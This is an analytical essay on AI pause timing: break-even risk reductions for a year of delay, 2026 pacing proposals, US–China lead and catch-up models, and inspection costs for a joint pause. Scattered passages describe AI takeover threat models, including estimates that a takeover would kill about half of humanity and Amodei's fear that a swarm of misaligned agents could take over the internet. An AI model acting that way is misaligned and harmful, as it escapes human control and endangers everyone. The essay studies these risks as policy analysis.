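Bostrom and Christiano disagree partly about how large the danger is. Christiano puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 50% if companies build AI as fast as they can. If the launch risk is that high, an extra year of phase 1 is worthwhile even when a pause is certain to follow. With the rates in the example, the extra year lowers the risk at launch from 25% to 22.5%, which more than justifies the delay at either death rate.

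## How much risk reduction should a year of delay require?

In a 2025 discussion on LessWrong, several people said how much a year of delay would have to lower the risk from AI to be worthwhile. Their answers ranged from 0.002 to 1 percentage point.

*Winning the power to lose* (Grace, 2025) compared accelerationists who gain control of AI policy to a dog that escapes onto a road. The dog has beaten her owner, but her survival depends on whether the road is safe. Grace argued that nearly everyone wants a great future and wants to stay alive, so the dispute over AI is mainly about facts. Several readers replied that values divide people too. Barnett said that even people who agreed on every prediction could disagree about how bad it would be to lose their ageing parents because of a delay.

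### What each figure counts

About 1% of the world's people die each year. One reader, Logan Riggs, reasoned that if AI would save them, a year's delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk of doom by at least 1 percentage point. This is the person-affecting view with a rounded death rate. Riggs put the risk of doom at about 10%. At that level of risk, using the actual death rate of 0.76% and allowing for the chance that the launch fails anyway, a year of work would have to lower the risk by about 0.7 percentage points to break even, which is about 7% of the total risk.

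Riggs did not follow his own rule strictly. He would accept a two-year delay to reduce a 1% risk to almost nothing, which is about half a percentage point per year of delay. He also said that someone who cares mostly about their young children should accept a year's delay for a reduction of 0.1 percentage points, or possibly 0.02, because children rarely die. The break-even figure depends on the death rate of the people the speaker has in mind.

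Another reader, Michael Dickens, pointed out that the 1-point rule holds only for someone who doesn't care at all about people not yet born. Riggs agreed that counting them would lower the figure drastically. Barnett later explained that he gives distant generations little weight in such decisions because he doubts that anyone can know what a change in the pace of AI would do over billions of years. He noted that experts disagree about the effects of housing policy over just the next twenty or thirty years.

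If deaths were the only cost of delay, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt would wait a year to reduce existential risk by 0.002 percentage points. He put the yearly death rate at 0.7%, which is 350 times as large, so he treats an existential catastrophe as about 350 times as bad as the death of everyone alive. Bostrom's argument about astronomical waste gives the future far more weight, and would justify waiting a year for a reduction 20,000 times smaller.

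With all costs included, Greenblatt's figure is 0.1 percentage points. Nearly all of it comes from other dangers, such as a nuclear war or pandemic that disrupts society during the delay. He assumed the US government was already acting strongly against AI risk, and he put the chance of a shock that left AI under worse governance at around 1% a year. If such a shock raised the launch risk by 10 points, each year of waiting would add 0.1 points of risk, matching his figure. The 0.1 should be compared with the gain from safety work alone, because using a gain already reduced for worsening politics would count the same danger twice.

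Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, first thought that 0.1 percentage points was far too high for society as a whole. He said he would be extremely surprised if any government knowingly accepted a 0.1% risk of extinction to get AGI a year sooner, and he guessed that society's limit was closer to 0.01%. He accepted Greenblatt's figure once he understood that it included background risks.

A 0.1% risk of extinction amounts to 8.2 million expected deaths, so a government that refused Habryka's trade might give up as many as 62 million lives to avoid that risk. Greenblatt replied that governments already accept large risks from nuclear weapons that they could reduce at some cost. He also suspected a bias towards the status quo. People might refuse to add 0.1 percentage points of risk to get AI a year sooner, yet also refuse a year's delay that would remove 0.1 points. Someone who gives both answers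 prefers whatever schedule they already expect, so they have no single break-even figure.

### What most people would accept

Barnett and Greenblatt also disagreed about which figure fits ordinary morality. Barnett thought the figure was closer to 1 point than to 0.1, because societies spend heavily on health care and very little on preventing extinction. Greenblatt answered that societies spend even less on defeating ageing, and that most people care more about their children growing up. He suggested starting from the death rate of Americans in their thirties, about 0.25% a year, and roughly halving it to account for this concern.

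Barnett replied that much of medicine and public health, including campaigns against smoking, slows the damage of ageing without being described that way. Greenblatt partly conceded this, but guessed that people would still say they care five to ten times as much about saving children and younger adults as about letting people live to 130. If so, and if nearly everyone who dies in an ordinary year is old, the break-even figure falls from 0.76 points to between about 0.08 and 0.15.

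Spending is weak evidence for either side, just as private savings are weak evidence about concern for distant generations.

People may also reject a gamble that raises their life expectancy. One reader imagined injecting a friend's six-year-old daughter with a drug that had a 10% chance of killing her and a 50% chance of letting her live to 200. The girl would gain decades on average, but her mother would still object. Anyone who feels the same about launching advanced AI will want to delay for a smaller reduction in risk than the death rate implies.

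A few people on one forum cannot show what the public would accept, and neither can surveys that ask only how likely a catastrophe is. In a February 2026 survey, 59 attendees of one event gave a median estimate of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Two people who agree on 25% may still disagree about waiting a year to lower it to 24.9%. A survey that measured a break-even figure would have to offer a specific reduction in risk in exchange for a specific delay in new treatments. It could also ask some people about a delay and others about an acceleration, to test for the bias Greenblatt suspected.

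### Whether the 1-point rule ends in extinction

In another forum discussion that year, Habryka argued that following the 1-point rule would probably destroy humanity. He said that a society that delays AI only if each year of delay cuts the risk by more than 1 point is accepting at least a 1% chance of extinction each year in exchange for faster progress. At 1% a year, the chance of extinction within a century is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

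This calculation assumes that people take the risk again every year, but they would take the risk of a single launch only once. That launch may be much more dangerous than 1%, because the 1 point is only the reduction that another year would bring. If research removes a fifth of the remaining risk each year, a planner who follows the rule launches once the risk falls below 5%. If research removes only a fiftieth, the planner launches at any risk below 50%. When research is slow, the rule can therefore allow one launch almost as dangerous as Habryka's century of smaller risks. The 50% threshold is so high partly because the rule ignores the chance that the launch fails even after a delay. A planner who allows for that chance would wait until the risk had fallen to about 34%.

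If AI arrives as a series of systems, each with its own 1% chance of causing extinction, the risk repeats. But the death rate justifies a 1% risk only while about 1% of people die each year. Suppose the first system works and cuts the yearly death rate to 0.07%, as in Bostrom's model. A planner should then accept at most about 0.07 percentage points of extra risk to save lives by getting the next system a year sooner. Over a century, yearly risks of that size add up to about 7%. One participant gave Habryka a similar answer, expecting no more hard choices between human control and longer lives after the transition to AI.

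Habryka's arithmetic is right if the cures keep failing to arrive. Companies might release a stronger system every year, each with a 1% risk, expecting each one to end disease. Because the death rate would stay high, the rule would keep allowing a high risk.

A planner who counts only people alive today might accept a permanent 1% yearly risk of extinction if the cures arrived. With a yearly death rate of 0.07% from other causes, people would live another 93 years on average, compared with 40 now. Humanity would still be more likely than not to die out within 70 years. The planner's reasoning is consistent, but few people would want this outcome. As another participant noted, people who say they care only about the present population would probably also care about children born in the next twenty years. Counting those children makes extinction worse and lowers the break-even figure.

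### How much a pause would lower the risk

Barnett and Greenblatt roughly agree about the chance of extinction. Barnett put the probability that AI directly causes it within 30 years at about 4%. Greenblatt estimated about 6% by multiplying an 85% chance that transformative AI arrives, a 30% chance that it then takes over, and a 25% chance that a takeover kills everyone. On a podcast from Redwood Research, he put the chance of a takeover slightly higher, at about 35%.

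Greenblatt also counts takeovers that leave survivors. He expects a takeover to kill about half of humanity on average and to make life worse for some survivors, so he considers it roughly as bad for people alive today as three fifths of them dying. If a year's delay is as bad as 0.5% of people dying, he would wait a year to remove a fortieth of the takeover risk, or 0.75 percentage points. This is close to Riggs's figure and also gives no weight to future generations.

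Greenblatt expects far more than that from a pause at the right moment, when AI systems can do all the work that safety research needs but are not yet far beyond human ability. Without a pause, he thinks people might have only a few months with such systems before much stronger ones replace them, and might spend about 7% of their effort on safety. A two-year pause could give them roughly ten times as long and raise that share to about 70%. He guessed this would cut the takeover risk by about half, or perhaps a third. Elsewhere in the discussion, he said a pause of five years or less could easily halve it.

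These are guesses, and part of the gain comes from moving effort to safety, which companies could also do without a delay. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), Greenblatt estimates the takeover risk at 7% with strong international cooperation and ten years for safety work, and at 75% if hardly anyone makes an effort. That difference also reflects cooperation and spending as well as time.

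Barnett doubted that even a long, well-timed pause would reduce existential risk by more than a tiny amount. He argued that technologies become safer through use, and he thought the theoretical research popular on LessWrong had done almost nothing to make existing AI systems safe.

Greenblatt's proposal would still let people learn from using AI, since he would halt only advances in general ability and let companies keep finding uses for their existing systems. He also argued that very fast progress would itself interrupt the learning that Barnett values, because people would have only months to study each system before relying on its successor. A reader of Barnett's 2026 post similarly argued that society adapts to a technology more easily when change is gradual.

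The table compares the stated break-even figures with four possible gains from a year's delay. Halving a 30% risk over five years lowers it by 3 percentage points a year if each year contributes equally. Halving Barnett's 4% risk in the same way lowers it by 0.4 points a year. The last two columns illustrate very small effects, in which a year's delay removes a hundredth or a thousandth of Barnett's 4%.

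| Break-even figure | Gain of 3 points | Gain of 0.4 points | Gain of 0.04 points | Gain of 0.004 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point (Riggs) | Delay | Go ahead | Go ahead | Go ahead |
| 0.1 points (Greenblatt, all costs) | Delay | Delay | Go ahead | Go ahead |
| 0.01 points (Habryka, for society) | Delay | Delay | Delay | Go ahead |
| 0.002 points (Greenblatt, deaths only) | Delay | Delay | Delay | Delay |

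If Greenblatt is right about the gain, even someone who counts only people alive today should want the delay. A participant in the second discussion took this view. Given their estimates of the danger, the 1-point rule would probably justify waiting about ten years before building vastly superhuman AI. They saw only about a 7% chance that the world would do as much about the risk as the rule justified. The choice of break-even figure matters more to people who share Barnett's low estimate of the risk but think a pause would work.

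People disagree about how much a delay would reduce risk partly because they disagree about how quickly AI will improve once it can automate AI research. Greenblatt would slow development only as much as needed to leave at least two and a half years between that point and vastly superhuman AI. He suggested measuring how much AI is speeding up research and using the results to forecast that gap. People who disagree about the gap now could then agree in advance on what would trigger a slowdown.

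## Pacing proposals of 2026 and the risk of a worse political setting

In the summer of 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help develop ways of deliberately slowing AI, but they did not call for a pause. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, they wanted the option to slow down because every company and country feels pressure not to do so alone. Most timing models leave out this pressure because they assume that whoever waits will also be the one who launches.

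### What Amodei and the AI Futures Project propose

Amodei thinks a pause would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak to act on their own or deceive anyone effectively. He compares trying to make those models safe to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can teach researchers far more, so he believes that "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, though he does not say by how much.

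He changed his mind because AI has been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and because the Hugging Face hack showed what a swarm of misaligned agents will do. He fears that such a swarm could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. He proposes three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside each frontier company with nearly the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Democratic governments would then try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Companies would keep training models throughout.

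In November, Amodei (2026) turned to legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposes limiting how fast AI can improve itself. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors. Regulators could also block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety, though Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that he gives no values for the thresholds. Anthropic has meanwhile postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks and is testing a 14-day waiting period.

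These measures would delay advanced AI by much less than a year. Lifland estimates that a 60- to 90-day waiting period, applied to every improvement from January 2027, would delay AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day waiting period would delay it by about four weeks. Postponing one training run for six weeks would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime. All of these figures are middle values from very uncertain forecasts.

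Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a research group headed by Kokotajlo. In August 2026 the group published its own proposal, *How to Pace the US Frontier*. As Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, describes it, the proposal lists four ways to slow a frontier company:

- Stop improving frontier models for a time and use all computing power to serve customers.
- Reserve minimum shares of computing power for customers and for published safety research, such as 70% and 25%.
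- Allow a company to do AI research only with models that are, for example, nine months old.
- Cap the existential risk each company may run, for example at 1% a month, with outside assessors judging the risk.

The last option is less strict than it sounds. If three companies each took an independent 1% risk of catastrophe every month, the chance of at least one catastrophe within a year would be about 30%.

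### Why a lead limits delay

The AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its nearest rival, but that the rival would take about a year to catch up if the leader stopped advancing. Catching up would take longer than the current lead because much of a follower's progress comes from copying the leader, and it would have less and less to copy.

In a second paper, Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, works out the relationship. Let G be the gap in capability when the leader halts, a the speed of the rival's own research, and δ the share of the gap that the rival closes each month by copying. The rival then catches up after

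ln(1 + δG / a) / δ months

For a six-month lead to last twelve months, copying must account for about 80% of the rival's progress when the halt begins. The share would have to be 94% with a four-month lead and 58% with an eight-month lead. Nobody has measured this share, so these percentages only show what the AI Futures Project's two judgements imply.

A separate estimate supports the same conclusion. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six or seven months behind the United States, and would be thirteen or fourteen months behind if it could not follow American companies so closely. It compares Chinese companies to a cyclist riding in another's slipstream, because they train on the output of American models, reuse methods that American companies have already proved, and sometimes obtain smuggled American chips.

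If the leading country uses up a one-year lead on an early pause, it will have little left when AGI is ready, which is when Bostrom expects a pause to help most. Amodei therefore wants to extend the lead as well as use it to slow down. He insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports, and he supports tighter limits on chip exports and on the copying of American models.

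Lifland thinks the budget is far too small, because making the risk very low will take many years of slowdown and the American lead is much shorter than that. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China insisted on racing, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing. Amodei rejects such a pause.

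### How likely a rival launch has to be

Suppose that a launch today carries a 20% risk of catastrophe and that a year of work would lower it to 16%. A less careful rival would launch at a risk of 40%. If the delay creates a chance q that the rival launches first, the overall risk after a year is

(1 − q) × 16% + q × 40%

This equals the original 20% when q is one in six. The delay makes a catastrophe less likely only if it raises the chance of a rival launch by less than one in six. If AI could prevent nearly all deaths, counting the people who die during the year lowers that limit to about one in seven.

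The table shows how the limit changes with the rival's carelessness and the gain from a year's work.

| Rival's launch risk | Limit if a year lowers the leader's risk from 20% to 16% | Limit if a year lowers it from 20% to 19% |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 44% | 17% |
| 40% | 17% | 5% |
| 80% | 6% | 2% |

If a year's delay adds little safety, even a small increase in the chance that a rival launches first makes waiting the wrong choice. The acceptable increase is also smaller if the rival might launch first without any delay. If that chance is already 30%, the delay in the main example is worthwhile only if it adds no more than about 12 percentage points, because the leader's extra safety would often go unused.

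The analysis so far has counted a safe launch by the rival as a full success. Amodei and many others would disagree, since they fear what an authoritarian government would do with superintelligence. If a safe launch by the rival were only half as good as one by the leader, the limit would fall from 17% to about 7%.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, thinks Amodei asserts this danger more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he asks how a slight advantage in AI models would turn into military domination, when factories, energy, minerals and alliances also matter. If AI becomes powerful enough to outweigh these factors, he sees no reason to assume that the United States would still control it. His questions weaken the case for treating a Chinese lead of a few months as a disaster. They matter less for a superintelligence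 that its makers can control, because its first owner might gain a permanent advantage.

How much a year's halt raises q depends on the catch-up time, which nobody knows precisely. If it were equally likely to be anything from 9 to 18 months, the rival would catch up during a one-year halt in a third of cases, but it might still not launch first. In Gan's calculation, a leader that halts for three years while the rival continues loses its lead but still finishes first, in month 40, because once the rival is ahead it has nobody to copy and its own research runs at only 13% of the leader's speed. A rival with better chips or more of its own ideas would be far harder to overtake.

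### What one more month is worth

Gan's paper on risk ceilings models a single company during the period from the first AI that fully automates software engineering to one that outperforms top human experts at almost everything. At full speed this takes 18 months. The company divides its computing power, which doubles every six months, between customers, research to make AI more capable, and safety research.

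The model includes both state risk and transition risk. State hazard comes from running existing models, and step hazard from advancing to a stronger one. At capability F, the total hazard per month is

[h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e^(−S)

where h is the state hazard, k is the step hazard for each unit of progress, and S is accumulated safety knowledge. Slowing down adds months of state hazard, so it helps only because S keeps growing.

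The value of one more month of pause is

m × A − w

Here m is the safety knowledge the month adds, A is the total hazard still ahead, and w is the hazard of keeping the current model running for that month. At the start, m is about 0.086, A is 1.386 (equivalent to a 75% probability of catastrophe), and w is 0.002. A one-month pause then removes 0.117 of hazard, or about 2.9 percentage points of risk. It removes more than twice as much if the company moves its capability researchers' computing power into safety work during the pause.

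In this model, a pause soon becomes less useful. After about month 16, each extra month of pausing adds risk, because the current AI model is already dangerous to run and new knowledge can reduce little of the hazard still ahead. Bostrom's case for a late pause depends on safety research speeding up as AI models improve. Gan tests this by assuming that research becomes three times as productive by the end, while half of what researchers learn at the start becomes obsolete. Under these assumptions, the best time to begin a one-year pause moves to month 9, and the risk falls to 27%. Pausing at the start would leave it at 30%, so the timing matters much less than whether there is a pause.

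The plan that reduces risk the most has the company spend a whole year on safety research and then follow its original development path a year late. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so the same path takes an eighth of it instead of half, and the company gives the rest to safety. Under Gan's main estimate of how productive safety research is, this plan leaves a 2% risk. If the research is only 69% as productive, the plan leaves an 8% risk, compared with 75% at full speed.

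Under this plan, customers receive nothing for 30 months and lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years. A version with seven and a half months of pure safety research reduces the five-year loss to about 4%, although customers lose half the value over the first two years. At the main estimate, this version leaves an 8% risk. The five-year losses look small because AI services become far more valuable towards the end of that period.

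The severe plan would also withdraw the existing models that hospitals and researchers use, whereas most advocates of delay assume people would keep them. Gan also assumes that computing power keeps doubling even while the company sells nothing for two and a half years. Without sales revenue or government funding to replace it, the company could hardly afford the computing growth that the plan depends on.

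The inputs are judgements, as Gan says. The 18 months, the 75% and the judgement that strict regulation would cut the risk to 40% all come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan adds the assumption that such regulation works like a one-year pause at the start, and sets the productivity of safety research to match. Because Gan builds in the assumption that a year of safety work helps a great deal, the model's results cannot be evidence for it. Other forecasters give much lower estimates of the risk. Gan cites one group's estimate of 25% for an AI takeover by 2100, and surveys in which the median AI researcher gives 5% to 10%.

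If safety research achieves nothing, slowing down can increase the risk. Reserving computing power for customers and safety then raises it by 5.4 points, and restricting AI research to older models raises it by 16.8 points, because the company spends more time with dangerous systems without learning from it.

### Pausing alone or together

Gan's second paper adds a rival that starts six months behind and does half as much for safety. If both countries race, the probability of a global catastrophe is 80%. If the leader pauses for a year and continues its safety research, the probability falls to 29%, even though the rival keeps going. If both pause for a year, it falls to 27%.

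On these numbers, a country considering a one-year pause should not wait for an agreement, because an agreement adds only two points to the benefit. An agreement matters for longer pauses, because a leader that pauses alone for more than twelve months loses its lead. With an agreement, both countries can pause for two years, which lowers the risk to 7%.

All of this assumes that the first country to finish also makes the other country's AI safe, perhaps by intervening against it. If each country's AI instead stays dangerous until that country finishes its own development, a joint two-year pause leaves a risk of 79%, because the rival eventually builds the same systems with weaker safety work and what the leader learned does not protect anyone from them.

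The effect on risk also depends on how the leader slows down. If the rival is racing, a monthly cap on risk and a restriction to older models both lower the leader's own risk but raise the world's, because they slow the leader mostly towards the end, when the rival can catch up at a dangerously high level of capability. Reserving computing power spreads the delay more evenly.

Even a joint pause becomes harder to maintain over time. Each country's computing power keeps growing, so a secret programme that starts later could reach the frozen frontier faster, leaving the other country less time to notice and respond. A rival that starts cheating at once takes 12 months to reach it, compared with 8.6 months if it starts a year into the pause and 5.7 months if it starts after two years.

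To deter cheating, inspectors must find a secret programme at a rate of at least 0.383/w a month, where w is the response time in months and 0.383 measures how tempting cheating is. The required rate rises from 0.032 at the start to 0.044 after a year and 0.067 after two. In Gan's example, inspections cost more than the agreement is worth to each country once the required rate exceeds 0.056, which happens in month 19. If inspections cost half as much, the agreement lasts until month 32, and if they cost twice as much, it fails from the start.

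A one-year pause fits within these limits. The AI Futures Project's Plan A is much more ambitious, with the United States and China pausing in 2035 and restarting in 2040. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* says the plan reads a bit like a fairy tale. A five-year pause would require much cheaper inspections or other safeguards.

Deterrence is also limited. At the minimum rate, cheating is no longer worth the risk, but inspectors catch it in time in only 32% of cases, so a government that cheats anyway usually succeeds. Gan invented the values that countries place on winning and surviving, and says that no evidence guides them, so month 19 illustrates the method but is not a basis for a treaty.

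### How a pause could backfire

Bostrom describes several ways a pause could backfire, and the AI Futures Project shares one of his worries, that a stockpile of unused computing power could make later progress dangerously fast. This can be tested in Gan's model by assuming that safety research achieves nothing. Under that assumption, a one-year pause at the start still lowers the risk by 4.7 points, because the company afterwards passes through the most dangerous levels more quickly. Pausing after about month 13 raises the risk. The result for early pauses depends on each step being equally dangerous at any speed. If people make more mistakes when they hurry, the stockpile could easily do harm.

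A company could cheat without a hidden data centre by describing capability research as safety research. Inspectors can detect large amounts of computing power, but they have more trouble telling the two kinds of research apart.

Whether the United States would keep its lead over China in a slowdown depends largely on chips. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that it could, because it has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. As AI does more of the research, having more computing power becomes like having more researchers. ChinaTalk also expects that limits on American companies would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it. If the companies delayed only their releases, China would have fewer new models to learn from, and the gap might widen.

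Parrack considers what could upset this, including export controls failing and China pooling its computing power while American companies keep theirs separate. Chinese companies can already get around the controls by renting advanced American chips in Southeast Asian data centres, according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*, and Trump has been willing to sell China some powerful chips directly. In Gan's calculation, a rival six months behind with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. A leader that halted for a year would then very likely lose its lead.

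Measures that protect the American lead may make an agreement harder. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, which called Amodei's proposal an attempt "to curb China’s AI development through technological barriers". China could also retaliate by restricting the rare earths that American weapons need. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, expect the opposite, because a larger lead would give the United States more time and more leverage in negotiations. Both effects are plausible, and nobody has yet tested which is stronger.

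War and militarisation count against delay only if the extra year makes them more likely than racing would. A longer contest gives governments more time to bring AI companies under military control, and a country that sees its lead shrinking may become more aggressive. But racing could also lead to war, because a country that sees its rival about to gain overwhelming power may strike first. Bauschard asks how China would react to that prospect. If a war would raise the leader's launch risk to 40%, then by the earlier arithmetic, a year that lowers the risk from 20% to 16% is worthwhile as long as it adds less than a one-in-six chance of such a war.

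Lost investment is a smaller problem. Investors might withdraw during a pause, and data centre construction would then take time to recover, so a one-year pause could delay AI by two years. At most this doubles the deaths from delay, which in the same example amounts to about 1.3 points of risk, well below the 4 points gained. Slower construction would also shrink the stockpile of unused computing power.

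### A pause that never ends

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have gone further than a pause and proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Bostrom calls abandoning a technology "relinquishment", and he thinks a temporary pause is dangerous partly because it could lead to that.

If permanently giving up advanced AI would destroy nearly all the value of the future, a pause that lowers launch risk from 20% to 16% is a mistake when the chance that it never ends exceeds about 5%. The limit is much higher for someone who thinks life without advanced AI is fairly good. It is about 31% using the figures from Jones's model, in which a world without AI is worth 71% as much as a successful launch.

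A supposedly permanent ban on advanced AI is easier to reverse than extinction, since a later Congress can repeal it and rival countries would have a strong reason to press ahead. If all the leading countries joined an agreement that worked well, a long pause would be safe but could be hard to end, because none of them would fear being overtaken. They would then be more likely to give up advanced AI for good.

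This is why the rule for restarting matters. A pause that ends on a fixed date, as in Plan A, is less likely to last forever, but the date may come before the systems are safe. Lifland would prevent the development of existentially dangerous AI until people know with high confidence how to build it safely. This protects better against a premature launch, but the pause will never end if nobody reaches that confidence. Governments could combine the two by setting an end date and requiring a new decision to extend the pause, so that continuing it would need as much political support as starting it.

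### What a year could improve

A year's delay could also improve the political setting. In September 2026 the White House arranged a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. According to Axios, the two governments also agreed to a dialogue on superintelligence, with the next exchange due by November. A hotline could stop one country from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it does not let either check whether the other has paused. Fist and colleagues want governments to speed up work on technology for checking this. If a year of delay produced cheap and reliable inspections, it could make possible a longer agreement that no one could enforce today.

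The American public favours caution more than President Trump does. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Trump rejected Amodei's call on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". But according to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, four in five Americans want the government to keep safety rules even if they slow AI down, and only 2% think AI is advancing too slowly. The Democrats won large majorities in the November elections. Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 votes it needs in the Senate, but overriding a veto takes 67 votes there and 290 in the House. He expects more agreement on protecting companies' models from theft, which would also help preserve the lead.

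Fist and colleagues are unsure whether the benefits of pacing outweigh its drawbacks, partly because governments may regulate badly. They also fear that a public backlash would bring crude measures such as broad bans on new data centres. That risk is a reason to prepare rules early, even if no one ever uses them. One Google employee thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but signed the employees' statement because a planned response is better than a panicked one.

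The effect of a one-year delay also depends on when it happens. If AGI would otherwise arrive in 2028, the delay would move the launch past the end of Trump's term in January 2029, and the next president might be more or less willing to negotiate with China. If it would otherwise arrive in 2027, the delay would leave the decision with the same president and Congress, and any improvement would have to come from inspections, safety research and talks already under way.
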